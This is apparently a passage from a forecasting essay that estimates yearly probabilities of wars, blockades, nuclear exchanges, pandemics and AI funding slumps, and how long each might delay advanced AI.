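Betting markets gave higher figures. Manifold's *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2030?*, where traders use play money, stood at 35% in April 2026. Polymarket, where traders use real money, stood at 13% for an invasion by the end of 2027 on 29 July 2026, according to Orrery's *Will China invade Taiwan by December 31, 2027?* The table converts each forecast into a yearly chance, assuming a constant rate.

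| Forecast | Event | Chance given | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND Forecasting Initiative | Invasion, blockade or attack on the main island within six months | 1% | 2% |
| Metaculus question by casens | Full-scale invasion by 2028 | 10% | 5% |
| Metaculus, related question | Full-scale blockade before 2030 | 40% | 12% |
| Manifold | Full-scale invasion before 2030 | 35% | 11% |
| Polymarket, via Orrery | Invasion by the end of 2027 | 13% | 9% |

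The forecasts disagree partly because they cover different events. Polymarket counts an attack on any inhabited island, so it could pay out if China seized a small island near its own coast, even if no fab stopped working. Traders who bet against an invasion also want a return for tying up their money until the end of 2027, which pushes up the price of a bet that one will happen. On the day of the Polymarket reading, the 24-hour trading volume was only about $16,000.

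The Manifold figure looks too high. It covers the same invasion question as the Metaculus forecast, so the two should agree. If there is a 10% chance of an invasion by 2028, reaching 35% before 2030 would require a 28% chance of one in 2028 or 2029, given none earlier. The October intelligence points to greater risk in those years, but hardly that much.

Long-range political forecasts have a mixed record. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues examined forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting changes to borders. A forecast about Taiwan is more like the border questions than the nuclear ones, so expertise may not help much beyond the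 next few years.

A reasonable estimate for the chance of a war that shuts Taiwan's fabs for years is 1% to 4% a year, with the lower end more plausible for 2027 and the higher end from 2028. The chance of a damaging blockade is harder to judge, because only 90 people had answered the Metaculus question about a blockade, and one that ended within a few weeks would do little harm because Taiwan's fuel would last. The Straits Times reports that China is believed to have learned from the wars in Iran and Ukraine that it must move quickly and avoid a long struggle. That makes a blockade lasting months less likely than the 40% figure might suggest, and 1% to 5% a year seems more plausible.

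### Great-power and nuclear war

Great powers have fought each other in about nine wars since 1815, a rate of roughly 4% a year. The first was the Crimean War and the last was the Korean War, which counts only if China was a great power in 1950. There have been none since 1953. At 4% a year, the chance of a gap that long would be only about 5%, so the rate has probably fallen, perhaps because of nuclear weapons. Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary year with a war and one without to the 73 years since the last war, gives an estimate of 1.3% a year.

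The long peace since 1945 may not mean that war has become less likely. Clauset (2018), in *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars*, analysed 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. He found that the quiet since 1945 could easily be chance, and would have to last another 100 to 140 years to be statistically convincing evidence of a change. Braumoeller (2019), in *Only the Dead*, found no long-term decline in how readily states go to war or in how deadly their wars become. Few of these wars involved two great powers, so both studies are better evidence against a general decline in war than against a specific effect of nuclear deterrence on great-power war.

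Forecasters' estimates fall in a similar range. In October 2022, Metaculus forecasters gave a 45% chance of a great-power war by 2043, or about 3% a year, according to figures that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders collected. In May 2023, they gave a 23% chance of a third world war by 2050, or 1% a year. A brief naval battle between the United States and China might count as a great-power war without damaging either homeland. A long war with strikes on homelands is therefore less likely, perhaps 0.3% to 1% a year.

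Forecasters disagree by larger factors about nuclear war. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2024) asked about the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than ten million people by 2045. The median expert answered 5%, or about 0.24% a year, and the median superforecaster answered 1%, or about 0.05% a year. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders cite tournament figures in which about 30 superforecasters and experts gave a median chance of 2%, or 0.07% a year, that a nuclear war would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2050.

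Short-term forecasts can differ just as much. In October 2022, the forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance that Russia would detonate a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within a year at 16%. Six weeks later, Good Judgment, another group with a strong record, put it at 5%. Russia did not detonate one, but a single outcome is not enough to tell which forecast was closer. Nuclear weapons have not been used in war since 1945, so both groups had few past cases to learn from.

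### Pandemics and crashes

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate a roughly 1% annual risk of a pandemic like the 1918 influenza, which they say killed about 1% of humanity. They base this on a study that extrapolated a rising trend in epidemics, and it implies an 18% chance over 20 years. They assumed that such a pandemic would often be too mild or come too late to matter, and estimated a 5% risk that a natural pandemic would derail AGI. They added another 5% for engineered pandemics, since they expect AI to make dangerous pathogens, as well as vaccines, easier to design.

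Their starting figure may be too high. The same group of about 30 superforecasters and experts gave a median forecast of 3% for a natural pandemic that kills at least 1% of humanity by 2050, or about 0.1% a year. The essay sets aside lower forecasts like this one because they concern pandemics worse than that of 1918, but its own figure for 1918 is also 1%. The group gave the same 3% for an engineered pandemic. A range of 0.2% to 1% a year for a pandemic of either kind covers the disagreement. Covid-19 did not stop compute from growing, which suggests that only a much deadlier disease would cause a long delay.

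The essay bases its estimate for depressions on one case, the Great Depression. American patent applications fell by more than 40% during it and did not regain their earlier peak until the 1960s. One such event in 200 years gives a probability of 0.5% a year, or about 10% over 20 years. The essay assumes that half of such depressions would derail AGI.

But AI funding can slump without a depression. Chip sales slumped in 2001, when America had only a mild recession, and again after 2007. Two such slumps in about 26 years is a rate of 8% a year. The next one might not affect AI, so a fair range for an AI funding slump is 3% to 8% a year. That makes it more likely in any given year than a war that closes Taiwan's fabs.

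Some of the delay that followed a crash might have happened anyway. Investors would be most likely to abandon AI if progress had already disappointed them, and in that case advanced AI was further away than people thought even before the crash. A crash that began elsewhere, such as in government debt or because of a war, would more clearly be an outside shock.

### Does AI make war more likely?

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue that a country close to AGI could provoke an attack. Its rivals might expect to lose their export markets and military standing, and would have little time to act. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang predict sabotage for a similar reason.

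Even if this is right, faster AI progress would not necessarily make a delay from war more likely, because the formula depends only on the ratio of the two hazards. Suppose war has a hazard of 3% a year and advanced AI has a median wait of ten years. The chance that war comes first is then 30%. If the wait falls to five years and the hazard of war doubles to 6%, the chance is still 30%. A war that started because advanced AI was close would also come late, when the chips already installed might be enough to develop it. To cause much delay, the attacker would have to destroy or shut down data centres as well as fabs.

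The argument also assumes that leaders believe advanced AI is coming. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* suggests that China might move against Taiwan before its leaders take that idea seriously. They may see the next few years as their best opportunity, before slower growth and an ageing population weaken the country, and Xi may want to take the island in his lifetime. This fits the October reporting, in which US officials cited military readiness, corruption and elections to explain China's timing and did not mention AI.

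Dependence on Taiwan's chips may make a war over the island less likely. China and the United States both rely on Taiwan's fabs, so an attack would hurt China's economy and give the United States a strong reason to intervene. People often call this Taiwan's "silicon shield". It is probably weak, since China wants the island for political reasons. It also weakens as China loses access to the best chips, because China then has less to lose if a war destroys the fabs.

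TSMC's expansion in Arizona could make a war over Taiwan slightly more likely by reducing America's interest in defending the island, but it would also shorten the delay if a war came. The second effect is easier to estimate because we know how many wafers Arizona can make, but not how much chips affect a Chinese or American decision to fight. Nobody has measured how much AI raises or lowers the risk of war, so there is little basis for adjusting the forecasts above to account for it.

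### Yearly chances and likely delays

Hazard rates for separate shocks can be added. At rough midpoint estimates, a war that closes Taiwan's fabs, a great-power war that reaches homelands, a large nuclear exchange and a severe pandemic together have a hazard of about 4% a year. The chance that at least one comes before advanced AI is 22% if the median wait for advanced AI is five years and 37% if it is ten. Adding a funding slump at 5% a year raises these figures to 39% and 57%. All four percentages are somewhat too high, because one war could turn into another or set off a funding slump, and some of these shocks would cause no delay.

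The table shows how long each shock would delay advanced AI if it came before enough chips were installed to build it. The yearly chances are judgements based on the evidence above, except for the solar storm, whose range comes from the estimates described earlier. Distant wars have cut off important supplies twice since 2022, but that record is too short to support more than a rough figure, and there is no record to use for sabotage of AI companies.

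| Shock | Chance per year | Likely delay to advanced AI | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slump in AI funding | 3–8% | Six months to a year and a half | Low, since a slump could also follow from disappointing progress |
| War that closes Taiwan's fabs for years | 1–4% | One to three years | Low for the chance, moderate for the delay |
| Blockade of Taiwan lasting months | 1–5% | Up to nine months, part of it recoverable | Low |
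| Great-power war with strikes on homelands | 0.3–1% | Several years | Low |
| Large nuclear exchange | 0.05–0.25% | A decade or more, perhaps permanent | Low for the chance, moderate for the delay |
| Pandemic at least as deadly as that of 1918 | 0.2–1% | Months to a few years | Low |
| Distant war that cuts off energy or materials | 10% or more | Little or none | Moderate |
| Carrington-scale storm | A few tenths of 1% | Days to a month | Moderate |
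| Sabotage of one leading AI company | No usable estimate | Up to about three months | Low |
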